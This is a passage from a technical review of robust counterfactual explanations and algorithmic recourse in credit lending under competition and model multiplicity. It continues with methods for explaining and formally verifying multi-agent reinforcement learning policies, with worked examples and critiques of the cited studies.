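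The contrast comes partly from the experimental design. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues made the effect easier to change, so the first two methods always chose it. We can therefore infer little from the size of the drop about real lending, where the easiest change may sometimes be to a cause. Improvement-focused recourse also requires lenders to know which features cause repayment and which merely accompany it, and they seldom do. Even with partial knowledge, though, lenders can sensibly follow König and colleagues' recommendation to advise only changes that would make the applicant a better borrower.

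### When many applicants chase a few approvals

Advice can fail even if the lender never retrains and every applicant really improves. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated a lender that can make only a fixed number of loans. A model scores all applicants, the top ten get loans and leave, and the lowest successful score becomes the threshold the others are told to reach. Those still waiting then compete with each other and with newcomers in the next round.

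Each simulation began with 100 applicants, who had two randomly generated features. It ran for 50 rounds, and 8 to 12 new applicants joined each round. Fonseca and colleagues varied how easy it was to act on the advice and how applicants responded to it. In some versions applicants either met the target exactly or did nothing, while in others they could fall short or overshoot. The researchers repeated every simulation 20 times with different random numbers.

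They measured recourse reliability, the share of applicants who reached the previous round's threshold and then got a loan:

reliability = (number who reached the threshold and got a loan) / (number who reached the threshold).

In the first round, the lender turns down 90 people and tells each of them the score to reach. If half of them reach it, 45 people compete for ten loans, so reliability is at most 22%. Any newcomer with a high score lowers it further. When applicants met the target exactly or not at all, reliability was close to zero in the settings where at least about half of them acted and at least nine newcomers arrived in each round. The threshold barely moved because so many people were tied at it, so a lender that monitored only the threshold would have missed the problem.

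When applicants could overshoot, the threshold moved more. With only eight or nine newcomers for ten loans, it tended to fall, so the advice was reliable but people worked harder than they had to. Across all the simulations, the threshold was rarely stable, because stability requires the expected number of people above the old threshold to equal the number of loans, and nothing in the system ensures that.

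The applicants and the model in this simulation are artificial, and real lenders can often lend more when many good applicants apply. University places, which Fonseca and colleagues also discuss, fit the assumptions better. Their most useful suggestion is that institutions measure how many people reapply, how much they improve and how many newcomers arrive, then use the simulation to estimate how reliable their advice is. An applicant who hears that 22% of people who reach the target get a loan can decide whether trying to reach it is worth the effort.

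A certificate of Δ-robustness could in principle cover a moving threshold, which for the one-feature lender is a rise in b. But the size of the rise depends on how many other people receive advice and what it asks of them. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, therefore chooses the recipients and their target scores together, allowing for the shift that the advice will cause. In experiments on artificial and real data, giving each person their own target allowed more of the advice to remain valid but required more effort from applicants. A common target generally gave a better balance between validity and effort when a low or medium level of validity was acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a program to give advice in a similar simulation, aiming for each applicant to succeed within a set number of rounds.

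These methods help some applicants by giving others no advice or by requiring more of them. That may be more honest than telling 90 people to aim for ten places, but it lets the lender decide who gets the chance to improve. The methods also assume that applicants have only one lender. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) considers many applicants and many providers with limited capacity, and uses advice to distribute applicants among the providers. An applicant who would have to change a lot to satisfy one lender might need to change very little for another that still has money to lend.

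## Several models that disagree about the same applicant

If a lender trains its network twice on the same data from different random starting points, it usually gets two networks that are similarly accurate but treat some applicants differently. One may approve an applicant whom the other refuses, or both may refuse but differ in what would change the decision. This is called model multiplicity. Δ-robustness does not cover it, because Δ-robustness only considers bounded parameter changes, and equally accurate networks can have very different weights or even different architectures.

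Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, measured how often an explanation generated for one model stays valid for others that are equally accurate. They trained up to five networks with the same architecture and accuracy on a German credit data set. Using two existing methods, they generated 50 explanations for each network and tested them on the others. With two networks, 98% of the first method's explanations and 50% of the second's stayed valid. With five, the figures were 79% and 20%.

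### Three models and one applicant

Suppose a lender has three equally accurate models, and all three refuse an applicant. Model A would approve the applicant after a salary rise of at least £10,000, and model B after a rise of at least £13,000. Model C has a kink like those of the earlier made-up lenders, and would approve the applicant only after a rise between £9,000 and £12,000.

| Salary rise | A | B | C |
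|---|---|---|---|
| £9,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |
| £11,000 | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| £12,500 | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| £14,000 | Approves | Approves | Refuses |

No rise satisfies all three models, because B requires at least £13,000 and C accepts at most £12,000. A and C both accept rises from £10,000 to £12,000, and A and B both accept rises of £13,000 or more. If the lender takes a majority vote, a rise of £10,000 will get the applicant approved. If all three models must approve, or the lender hasn't yet decided which one to use, no rise guarantees approval.

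### Joining the networks into one

Leofante and colleagues look for advice that every model accepts. They start from a set of models that all refuse an application x, and define a robust counterfactual as an input x′, within a chosen distance of x, that all of them approve. To find one, they build a product network. It places the original networks side by side and feeds them the same input, with no connections between them. Let gⱼ be model j's score for refusal minus its score for approval. A few extra layers then compute

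v = 1 − (1/n) · Σ max(0, 1 − max(0, gⱼ)) and tⱼ = |gⱼ|.

Each term of the sum is 1 if model j does not favour refusal, and less than 1 if it does, so v is zero only when no model favours refusal. An input within the chosen distance is a robust counterfactual exactly when v = 0 and every output tⱼ is positive. The second condition rules out ties, in which a model has reached no decision.

For the three models above, let u be the rise in units of £10,000, with g_A = 1 − u, g_B = 1.3 − u and g_C = |u − 1.05| − 0.15. A rise of £11,000 gives −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, so v = 1 − (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or about 0.07. Because the question now concerns one network instead of three, an ordinary complete verifier could prove that v never reaches zero, and the lender would then know that no advice works for all three models.

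Deciding whether a robust counterfactual exists is NP-complete, as it is for a single network. It is at least as hard because a single network is a special case, and no harder because the product network grows only in proportion to the number of models. This construction doesn't work for robustness to noisy execution, which would require a copy of the network for each of infinitely many deviations. Leofante and colleagues first prove the result for networks with the same number and size of layers, then extend it to any mix of piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks of different shapes.

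The experiments used a mixed-integer program to search for the closest input that every network accepts. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units. Cost is the total change in all features, and an existing method produced the values in the single-model column.

| Data set | Accuracy | Cost for one model | Cost for two | Cost for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
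| Diabetes | 72% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Air pollution | 52% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The program found advice that satisfied all the models for every input Leofante and colleagues tried. They understate how much more change this required when they call the increase slight. On the diabetes data, satisfying five models took 42% more change than satisfying one, and on the pollution data it took almost three times as much. The pollution result means little, though, because those networks answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 52% of the time, so they had hardly learned anything. Leofante and colleagues could find only 22 inputs that all five classified alike. On the credit data the required change was small, but about half of the advice described applicants unlike any in the data.

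The method copes well with more models. With 50 credit networks, each explanation took about 12 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

### Letting a group of models decide

When no advice works for every model, the lender has to leave some models out. In *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2023) choose a group of models in which each model's advice also works for the others, and use that group to decide the case. Their method borrows from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that works out which of a set of conflicting claims can be accepted together.

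Two models attack each other if one approves the application and the other refuses it. A model and another model's advice attack each other if following the advice would not change the first model's decision. Each model and its own advice support each other, so an attack on one also counts against the other. If the lender ranks the models, for example by accuracy, a lower-ranked model and its advice cannot attack a higher-ranked one. A group of models and advice is acceptable if it contains no attacks and counters every attack from outside. The method selects the largest acceptable group, choosing at random if several tie.

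Suppose the lender ranks A, B and C equally and computes the cheapest advice for each: £10,000 for A, £13,000 for B and £9,000 for C. B rejects the applicant at £10,000, A at £9,000 and C at £13,000. Every pair therefore conflicts, so each acceptable group contains only one model and its advice, and the method picks one of the three at random. The method separates A and B even though both accept £13,000, because every model in a group must accept all the advice in it. A product network of A and B would find the £13,000.

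If the advice for C is £11,000 instead, A and C accept each other's advice and form the largest group, so the applicant is told that a rise of £10,000 or £11,000 would be enough. If C's advice is £9,000 again but A's is £14,000, the largest group is A and B, and the applicant is told £13,000 or £14,000. The applicant and the models are the same in all three cases, and only the advice that the lender's explainer happened to compute is different.

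Jiang and colleagues compare their method with two simpler rules that both follow the majority's decision. Augmented ensembling returns all the advice from the models in the majority, while robust ensembling returns only the advice that is valid for all of those models.

| Guaranteed property | Augmented | Robust | Argumentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns at least one model and one piece of advice | Yes | No | Yes |
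| Returns more than one model | With three or more models | With three or more models | Only under a further condition |
| The selected models agree on the application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The decision matches the majority's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every selected model accepts all the selected advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selects a model exactly when it selects that model's advice | Yes | No | Yes |

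They tested the rules on HELOC, COMPAS and the German credit data, using random sets of 10, 20 or 30 networks. Under the augmented rule, a piece of advice worked on average for only 53% to 76% of the other models in the majority. The robust rule left 34% to 70% of people with no advice. Argumentative ensembling always returned valid advice, but it did so by keeping only 22.5% to 58% of the models, so the advice could still fail on many of the rest.

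The robust rule fails partly because it is limited to advice the lender has already computed for one of the models. Leofante and colleagues instead searched all possible inputs and always found one that worked. Their networks were different, so the comparison is loose, but a joint search across the models would probably have helped many of the people the robust rule left without advice.

Jiang and colleagues report that their method does not compromise accuracy. Without a ranking of the models, it stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the majority vote on HELOC and COMPAS, but on the credit data with 30 models it scored 68.3% against the majority vote's 71.0%. With the models ranked by accuracy, it beat the majority vote in every test. By one of their theorems, however, a model ranked strictly above all the others belongs to every acceptable group, and the selected models always agree on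 the application, so the top model alone decides every case. Jiang and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on the same people they used to test the method. The method's score was therefore the highest score any single model got on those people, which doesn't show that the method would beat the majority vote on others.

In a longer study, *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) tried four definitions of an acceptable group and proved that they reduce to two. The looser one can in theory return advice without a model that supports it, though in tests it selected models together with their advice for over 95% of people. Selecting a group took almost no time with up to 30 models.

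The guarantee of validity covers the selected models, but not the lender's next decision. Suppose the applicant follows the £11,000 advice from A and C and reapplies. When the lender runs the method again, A and C approve and B refuses. The smallest change that would make A refuse lowers the rise to just under £10,000, which C would approve. The smallest change that would make C refuse increases the rise to just over £12,000, which A would approve. A and C therefore conflict, and B conflicts with both, so a lender choosing among the three at random would refuse the loan one time in three. Jiang and colleagues' program would approve the loan because it breaks ties in favour of the majority, but their definition does not require this tie-break. A lender can avoid the problem by keeping the group it selected the first time.

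### How many models the advice changes

An applicant who hears that some advice is "valid" may reasonably ask for how many models. Alfano and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation*, make this explicit with two quantifiers, ∀ for "all" and ∃ for "some":

| Type | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ∀∀ | All models agree on the application, and the advice changes every decision. |
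| ∀∃ | All models agree on the application, and the advice changes at least one decision. |
| ∃∀ | Some group of models agrees on the application, and the advice changes every decision in that group. |
| ∃∃ | Some group of models agrees on the application, and the advice changes at least one decision in that group. |

The last two definitions are equivalent, because the group may consist of one model. In Alfano and colleagues' example, three models refuse a loan. Asking for less than £10,000 would change one model's decision, but extending the term beyond ten years would change all three. Only the longer term is a ∀∀ explanation, so the definitions correctly identify the better advice.

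They are less helpful for A, B and C, where no ∀∀ explanation exists. A rise of £9,000, which satisfies one model, gets the same three labels as a rise of £11,000, which satisfies two. Alfano and colleagues therefore also count the sets of models, including the empty set, whose members agree on the application and all change their decisions. If every model refuses at first and the advice satisfies m of them, the count is 2ᵐ. This gives 2 for £9,000 and 4 for both £11,000 and £14,000, so it does not favour either of the two possible groups.

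The count can mislead when the models disagree from the start. Suppose models X and Y refuse an application and Z approves it. Advice that changes only X's decision has a count of 2 and leaves the applicant with two approvals, but advice that makes X approve and Z refuse has a count of 3 and leaves the applicant with only one approval. A lender that uses the count for recourse should count only changes from refusal to approval.

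### All the models that are nearly as good

A lender may have trained 30 networks, but countless others would have been about as accurate. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, try to cover them all at once. Let L(θ) be the training loss of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the model with the lowest loss. The near-optimal models, which researchers call the Rashomon set, are those with

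L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε.

This set can have a complicated shape, so ElliCE approximates it with an ellipsoid,

½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where changing the parameters quickly makes the model worse, and wide where it makes little difference. For a linear model with score θᵀx, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x is

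θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x).

If this value is at least the approval threshold, every model in the ellipsoid approves x. The check is a single calculation and needs no solver.

The one-feature lender from earlier approves when w · u − b ≥ 0, with w = b = 1. Suppose the ellipsoid lets either parameter shift by up to 0.1 if the other stays fixed. The advice must then satisfy u − 1 ≥ 0.1 · √(u² + 1), and the smallest safe rise is about £11,530, as it was under the L² bound. If the data determine w twice as precisely, so that it can shift by only 0.05, the smallest safe rise falls to about £11,145. The lender doesn't have to guess how far each weight might move. It still has to choose ε, which sets how much worse a model could be and still be a candidate for use, but it is better placed to judge that.

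Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the closest robust advice is unique and the advice for two applicants never differs by more than the applicants themselves do. The second result is robustness to input change with k = 1, which is not guaranteed for ordinary counterfactuals for neural networks.

ElliCE gives a weaker guarantee for neural networks because it freezes every layer except the last and builds the ellipsoid for that layer alone. The certificate therefore covers only networks that share the earlier layers. Networks trained from different random starting points are the standard example of multiplicity, but their earlier layers usually differ, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is local, and for separately trained networks the evidence comes from tests.

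The table gives some of these results. The interval method is Jiang and colleagues' check for bounded parameter changes, and T:Rex is Hamman and colleagues' method. One test retrained the networks from new starting points, and the other made small changes to the original network's weights. Advice passed only if every network in the test approved it.

| Data set | Method | Passed with retrained networks | Distance | Passed with altered weights | Distance |
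|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | ElliCE | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 5.06 |
| HELOC | Interval method | 100% | 4.00 | 96% | 5.70 |
| HELOC | T:Rex | 83% | 3.12 | 0% | 2.77 |
| Diabetes | ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| Diabetes | T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| Diabetes | ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| Diabetes | PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

ElliCE was also much faster. On HELOC it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7 for T:Rex and 242 for the interval method. Its lead in robustness is less certain. Turbal and colleagues gave each method about the same tuning time, so the slower ones could try fewer settings. On the German credit data, when tested with retrained networks, ElliCE, T:Rex and the interval method were almost level, with robustness of 98% to 100% and nearly the same distance.

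### Whether explanations should settle the case

Argumentative ensembling can change the decision on an application, whereas ElliCE and the product network do not. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, three models predict refusal and two predict approval. Advice generated for one refusing model mostly fails on the other two, while advice generated for either approving model also works on the other. The method therefore selects the two approving models and grants the loan. The same rule could also refuse an applicant whom most models would approve.

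Jiang and colleagues argue that the selected models provide a strong justification, because they agree on both the decision and what would change it. This agreement helps rejected applicants, who get advice that works for all the selected models, but it is a poor reason for the decision itself. For a model that approves, the "advice" is a change that would lead to refusal. The two approving models in the example prevailed because they agreed on how the applicant could have lost the loan, which has no obvious bearing on whether the applicant will repay it. If such agreement is a sign that the models have learned something real about similar applicants, the method should be more accurate than a majority vote. Without a ranking, it was about as accurate on two data sets and less accurate on the third.

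Without a ranking, the method's decision differed from the majority's for fewer than 2% of people on HELOC and COMPAS, and for 4% to 6% on the credit data. With a ranking by accuracy, the share on the credit data reached up to 17.5%. For these people, the outcome can depend on which explainer the lender uses, just as the group depended on the explainer for A, B and C. A dishonest lender could try several explainers and keep the one that gives the decisions it wants.

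Turbal and colleagues note that robustness alone does not ensure fairness. Jiang and colleagues' method lets a lender rank the models by a fairness measure, but in their experiments they ranked them only by accuracy and simplicity. Nobody has yet checked whether selecting models by their explanations favours some groups of applicants over others.

A lender can decide the application by majority vote and refer close votes to a person, an option that Jiang and colleagues mention from earlier work. It can then use the models' explanations only to choose what advice to give. With A, B and C, it could tell the applicant that a rise of between £10,000 and £12,000, or of £13,000 or more, would win the vote, but that a rise of £12,500 would not.

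## A team of trained agents asked why it did not follow another plan

A lender's network makes one decision about an applicant, whereas a team of robots makes hundreds of decisions, each of which changes the situation they face next. Developers often train such teams by reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and learn to prefer those that earn more reward. Someone watching the team is more likely to question its plan than a single robot's movement.

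*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) gives the example of three rescue robots. Robots II and III put out a fire, robots I and II then clear an obstacle, and robots I and III finally rescue a victim. A user might ask why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first, with robot II then putting out the fire by itself. The question is contrastive because it compares the team's plan (the fact) with the user's plan (the foil).

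### From a question to a formula

The user doesn't have to describe every movement. A query lists some tasks in order and names the robots that should do each one, and the team may do any other task at any point. Boggess and colleagues turn the list into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time:

P>0 [ ◇( τ₁ ∧ ◇( τ₂ ∧ ◇ … )) ].

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the listed tasks, ◇ means "at some point from now on", and P>0 means the probability is above zero. In the example, the formula is true, and the query therefore feasible, if the team's policy can produce at least one run in which robots I and II clear the obstacle and robot II later fights the fire alone.

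Checking this requires a model of the team that is small enough to search. In Boggess and colleagues' model, each state has one bit per robot and task, which is 1 if the robot has completed the task. The rescue team starts at (000, 000, 000), moves to (000, 100, 100) after the fire and to (010, 110, 100) after the obstacle, and ends at (011, 110, 101). The model leaves out the robots' positions and the networks' other inputs. To build it, the program runs the trained team, records a completed task whenever a robot earns a positive reward, and counts how often each state follows another. The model checker PRISM then searches the model for a path that satisfies the formula.

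If the model contains no path that completes the query, the sampled runs may have missed one. The program ranks the model's states by how much of the query the team has completed by the time it reaches them, and drops states where the team has already broken the query. It starts new runs from the highest-ranked states, adds what it observes to the model, and checks again. In the experiments, it made ten extra runs of at most 50 steps each.

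### Repairing the user's plan

If the check fails again, the program explains the failures one at a time. Suppose the user wants robots I and II to clear the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim alone, then robots II and III to fight the fire. The first task fails. The program collects the states in which the team has just cleared the obstacle and compares them with all the others using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which finds a shortest logical description that separates two sets. Here the description includes the condition that robots II and III have already put out the fire, so the first explanation is that the team must put out the fire before clearing the obstacle.

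The program moves the fire to the front of the query and checks it again. Now the rescue fails, because robot I never rescues the victim unless the model includes robot III. After the program adds robot III, the query is feasible, and the user receives both explanations.

The repaired query serves as a counterfactual explanation because it is a plan close to the user's that the team could follow. In this example, it is the same as the team's original plan.

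### What "must" and "feasible" mean

The model contains only what the trained team did. The robots may be unable to reach the obstacle until the fire is out, or they may be able to reach it but happened to learn to fight the fire first. The model is the same in both cases, and the explanation uses the word "must" in both. An operator would want to know which is true, because retraining could change the order if it is only a habit, but not if the fire blocks the way.

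Boggess and colleagues claim only that a query is infeasible "with high probability", given enough extra runs. Ten may not be enough. If the team would follow the user's plan in one out of every 20 runs from the chosen states, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten would include it. A network that turns its scores into probabilities in the usual way also gives every action at least a tiny chance. Strictly speaking, almost any physically possible plan is then feasible, and "infeasible" means that the plan was too rare to turn up in the runs.

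They do claim certainty when the answer is "feasible", but their proof does not justify it. They argue that a path through the model must correspond to a real run because each transition in the model comes from at least one real decision. Suppose the team sometimes completes tasks in the order A, B, C and at other times in the order B, A, D. If the same robots do A and B each time, both kinds of run pass through the same state of the model, although the robots may be standing in different places. The model therefore contains the path A, B, D, which the team may never take. The program could avoid this error by accepting a plan only after observing the team carry it out from start to finish.

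A correct answer of "feasible" can also leave the user's question unanswered. If the team follows the other plan once in a thousand runs, that answer doesn't explain why it usually follows its own.

### What the tests measured

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings. In one, some agents have to stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for the rest. The table shows the largest version of each setting.

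| Setting | Agents | Tasks | States in the model | Time for a feasible query | Time for an infeasible query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Food collection | 5 | 5 | 152 | 5 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 22 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1 second | 127 seconds |

With nine agents and five tasks, there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible combinations of completed tasks, but the model of the trained team has only 132 states. The method is fast because a well-trained team keeps to a few routes. For the same reason, the model contains little information about what the team would do if something forced it to leave those routes.

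In a user study, 88 people saw the team's plan, an infeasible alternative and an explanation of why it was infeasible, then judged whether a third plan was feasible. They answered 3.1 out of four questions correctly on average, compared with 0.6 when the explanations came from an adapted single-agent method. That method explains only the first failure and can miss the need for cooperation, so some questions were impossible to answer from its explanations. The gap therefore mainly shows that people need all the reasons a plan is infeasible. Still, guessing "yes" or "no" would give two out of four, so people with incomplete explanations must often have chosen "not sure" or drawn the wrong conclusion.

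Participants also rated the new explanations higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions. There was no significant difference in how reliable or trustworthy they thought the robots were.

### The gap between a model and the networks

A proof about a simplified model may not hold for the networks that control the robots. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, compared the two for teams of five to seven simulated drones that send each other messages. They trained decision trees to imitate the drones' networks, translated the trees into a PRISM model and checked 18 properties, of which 16 held. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. When they simulated the original networks, the results differed from the model's by less than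 0.6 percentage points.

This is encouraging, but the evidence that the trees behave like the networks comes from simulation. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. On a mission of 200 steps, a tree would therefore choose differently from its network about four times, and each different choice could take the drone somewhere the network would not. The average can also hide a rare action, such as an emergency stop, that the tree usually gets wrong. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, propose measuring the match between logical rules and an agent's behaviour separately for each action, which would reveal such errors.

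Small errors can also accumulate in the collision estimate. Farooq and Iqbal consider two drones at a time, replace the others with statistics from 1,000 test runs, and add up the results for all pairs. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so if each estimate is off by 0.08 percentage points, the total is off by 1.68. This possible error is larger than the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below that limit.

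### Robots with no shared clock

The method for temporal queries assumes a joint policy, which takes in the state of the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) drops this assumption. Each robot follows its own policy and observes only the cells near it, and the robots have no shared clock. A robot's log records the order of its own tasks, but not whether another robot finished a task before or after them.

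The program combines the robots' logs into a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow from one task to another means the first came earlier. Suppose robot 1 logs A then C, robot 2 logs C then D, and robot 3 logs B then D. Robots 1 and 2 did C together, and robots 2 and 3 did D together. The diagram has arrows from A to C, C to D, and B to D, but none between B and C, so the order of those two is unknown. If a user asks when robots 1 and 2 do task C, the answer is that A must be complete and B "may" need to be.

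To ask a "why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the robots don't do the task. The program compares it with the runs in which they did and reports what is missing. If only A is complete, for example, the answer could be that B may also need to be complete.

The word "may" is an improvement, because a method that forced all tasks into one order would present a guess as a condition. But "must" has the same weakness as before, because C might not depend on A even though A came first in the recorded runs.

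In a rescue setting with nine robots and seven tasks, the average diagram had eight nodes, while graphs from an adapted single-agent method had 534. The comparison is uneven because a diagram covers one run and the graphs cover all 100. Every run produced a different diagram, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 conditions, all worded with "may", so nobody could act on it.

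Boggess and colleagues also ran two small user studies. With the information from the diagrams, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the graphs. In the other study, 21 people did better with the new explanations on all three kinds of question ("when", "why not" and "what next"). That study's scenarios had only four robots and four tasks, so it does not show how people would cope with the warehouse answer.

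### Every state in which an action stays the same

A program can avoid the gap between model and network by querying the policy itself. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for a single action. It applies when a short list of discrete variables describes the agent's situation. For a simulated taxi, these are its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell counts as a change of 1, as does any change to the passenger's location or the destination.

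The search starts from the taxi's current state and works outwards, one unit of change at a time. If the policy chooses the same action in a state, the search continues to the neighbouring states; otherwise it records the state and does not continue from it. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region, and each of them is a semifactual. The recorded states nearest the start are the minimal counterfactuals. The search cannot miss a nearer one, because every state closer to the start than these has the original action and so cannot block the search.

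When the trained taxi is next to its passenger, it chooses "pick up", and the region contains three states that differ only in the destination. This is correct, because the destination does not affect whether the taxi should pick up the passenger. When the taxi drives south to fetch a passenger, the region contains 125 states. A half-trained taxi wrongly drives north from the same place, and its region contains only one state.

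A large region can be a misleading sign of stability, though Elashkin and Grumberg treat it as one when the taxi is navigating. In the 125-state example, the action stays the same under many changes to the passenger's location and the destination, but moving the taxi to a neighbouring cell changes it from "south" to "west", so the robustness radius is zero.

The answers are exact because the program tries every state it needs. The taxi's world has only 500 states, but five robots on a 20-by-20 grid have about ten trillion joint positions. For larger worlds, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. Their experiments involve one agent at a time, and they leave extending the regions from single actions to whole trajectories for future work.

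### Proofs over several steps

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) use a verifier to explain a sequence of actions. Given a run of k steps, they look for a set of inputs, each at a particular step, that is enough to force every action the network took. They also define a contrastive example as a set of inputs that, if altered, could change at least one of those actions.

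The direct approach joins k copies of the network, one for each step, through the rules of the environment and runs the verifier on the result. For ten steps, the combined network is ten times as large, and proof time can grow exponentially with size. Explaining each step separately is much faster but repeats information. For example, if the agent is heading for a target that doesn't move, fixing the target's coordinates at the first step fixes them for the whole run.

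The incremental method frees inputs one at a time, as VeriX does with pixels, and finishes each step before starting the next. While the inputs at later steps are still fixed, no later action can change unless the current one does, so each proof needs only one copy of the network.

Another method produces the smallest possible explanation. An explanation must contain at least one input from every contrastive example, or that example could still change an action. The method therefore finds all the contrastive examples and picks the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one from each. The table gives the results for an agent that moves around a grid, with times averaged over the runs that each method solved.

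| Method | Time | Inputs in the explanation | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at once | 304 seconds | 33 | 98% |
| Each step separately | 1 second | 34 | 99.9% |
| Incremental | 1 second | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest set, from contrastive examples | 39 seconds | 7 | 99.7% |

These proofs concern the network itself, an advantage over the model of the rescue team. But they cover a single agent whose network has only eight inputs, in runs of at most 14 steps. A second test used a wheeled robot with nine inputs and runs of up to eight steps. The contrastive examples are also less specific than the rescue team's queries, because they show that some action could change but not what would lead to the user's plan. The verifier could search for inputs that produce the actions in that plan, but Bassan and colleagues do not test this.

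### What a verifier can prove about a team

Other researchers verify what agents will do over time, without generating explanations. Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* summarises work by a group at Imperial College London on agents that perceive the world through neural networks. The group proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will ever reach a given state. If the number of steps is limited, an algorithm can decide the question, but the problem is in coNEXPTIME, where even checking a counterexample may take exponential time. The group encodes such questions as mixed-integer programs, as verifiers do for single networks. It also checks different courses of events in parallel, which often reveals a fault after a few steps.

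Hosseini and colleagues go further and prove some properties that have no time limit. Because no method can do this for every system, theirs sometimes returns no answer. Suppose the property is that a swinging pendulum eventually stands upright. The program searches for a run in which the pendulum is never upright and the whole system, including the agent's memory, returns to an earlier state. Such a run could repeat forever, so it disproves the property.

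To prove that something always holds, such as that a pole never tips over, the program looks for an invariant. This is a set of states that contains every possible starting state and that the system can never leave. If the pole is balanced in every state in the set, it stays balanced forever. Hosseini and colleagues proved this in under 12 seconds for a pole on a moving cart and a network with two layers of 16 units. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the program timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the four angle limits they tried. They also had to replace the curved functions in the physics with straight-line pieces, so the proofs cover the network exactly but the physics only approximately.

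Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with several agents was even smaller, with two or four agents, each with two layers of eight units, that had to spread out over landmarks. They checked only properties with a time limit, and proof time grew almost exponentially as they raised the limit step by step to nine. They report that the first agent always reaches a landmark and stays there, but does not always keep returning to one. With the limits they use, the first property implies the second, so they have probably swapped the labels.

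### Why the systems are so small

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain why progress is slow. Fast verifiers overestimate the set of states a system could be in after each step, and the error builds up because the next step starts from that overestimate. The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Agents that observe only part of the world usually need a memory, so the verifier has to determine which memories real experience could have produced, and it may raise false alarms if it allows impossible ones. Methods are also hard to compare because there are no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps.

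Verifying each agent separately can reduce the work. Marzari and colleagues take this approach, defining a cooperative team as unsafe if any one agent can break the rule. They leave open when this is enough to guarantee the safety of the whole team. It is not always enough, because two robots may both obey the rule "never enter an occupied cell" and still collide by entering the same empty cell at the same moment.

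Some of the Imperial College group's methods avoid the limit on the number of agents. For certain systems of identical agents, the group can compute how many agents it must check for the result to hold for a team of any size. It used this to verify algorithms that robot swarms use to gather or forage. Those agents follow ordinary programs, though, and Kouvaros lists teams of unlimited size with neural components as future work.

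### A human teammate who departs from the plan

None of these methods has certified a contrastive explanation against deviations by a human teammate. Suppose a firefighter takes the place of robot III. The explanation that robot I needs help to rescue the victim comes from runs in which robot III always behaved as trained. If the firefighter arrives a minute late, robot I might wait, or it might leave to do something else. The sampled model cannot show which, because it was built from runs in which nobody was late.

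A stronger guarantee seems possible in principle. In Hosseini and colleagues' systems, the environment may respond to the agents in several ways, and a proof covers all of them. A modeller could treat the person as part of that environment, free to make any move from a stated set. Suppose the explanation is that the robots would have reached the victim within ten steps if the person had cleared the obstacle first. It would be robust to the person's deviations if

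the robots reach the victim within ten steps for every h in H,

where H is the set of all the ways in which the person might carry out the plan, for example with each task up to two steps late. Bassan and colleagues' rules for the environment also allow several possible next states, so their explanations could take in a person in the same way. The closest existing result may be one that Kouvaros describes, a procedure that computes the highest ratio of faulty to working agents that a swarm can tolerate. It too applies only to agents without neural networks.

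Even ten steps would be hard for current verifiers to handle when several agents have memory. Choosing H is as awkward as choosing δ for a loan applicant, since a broad H could leave few explanations that pass, while a narrow one would exclude what real people do. The user studies provide no data on this, because the participants read about the robots and answered questions but never worked alongside them.

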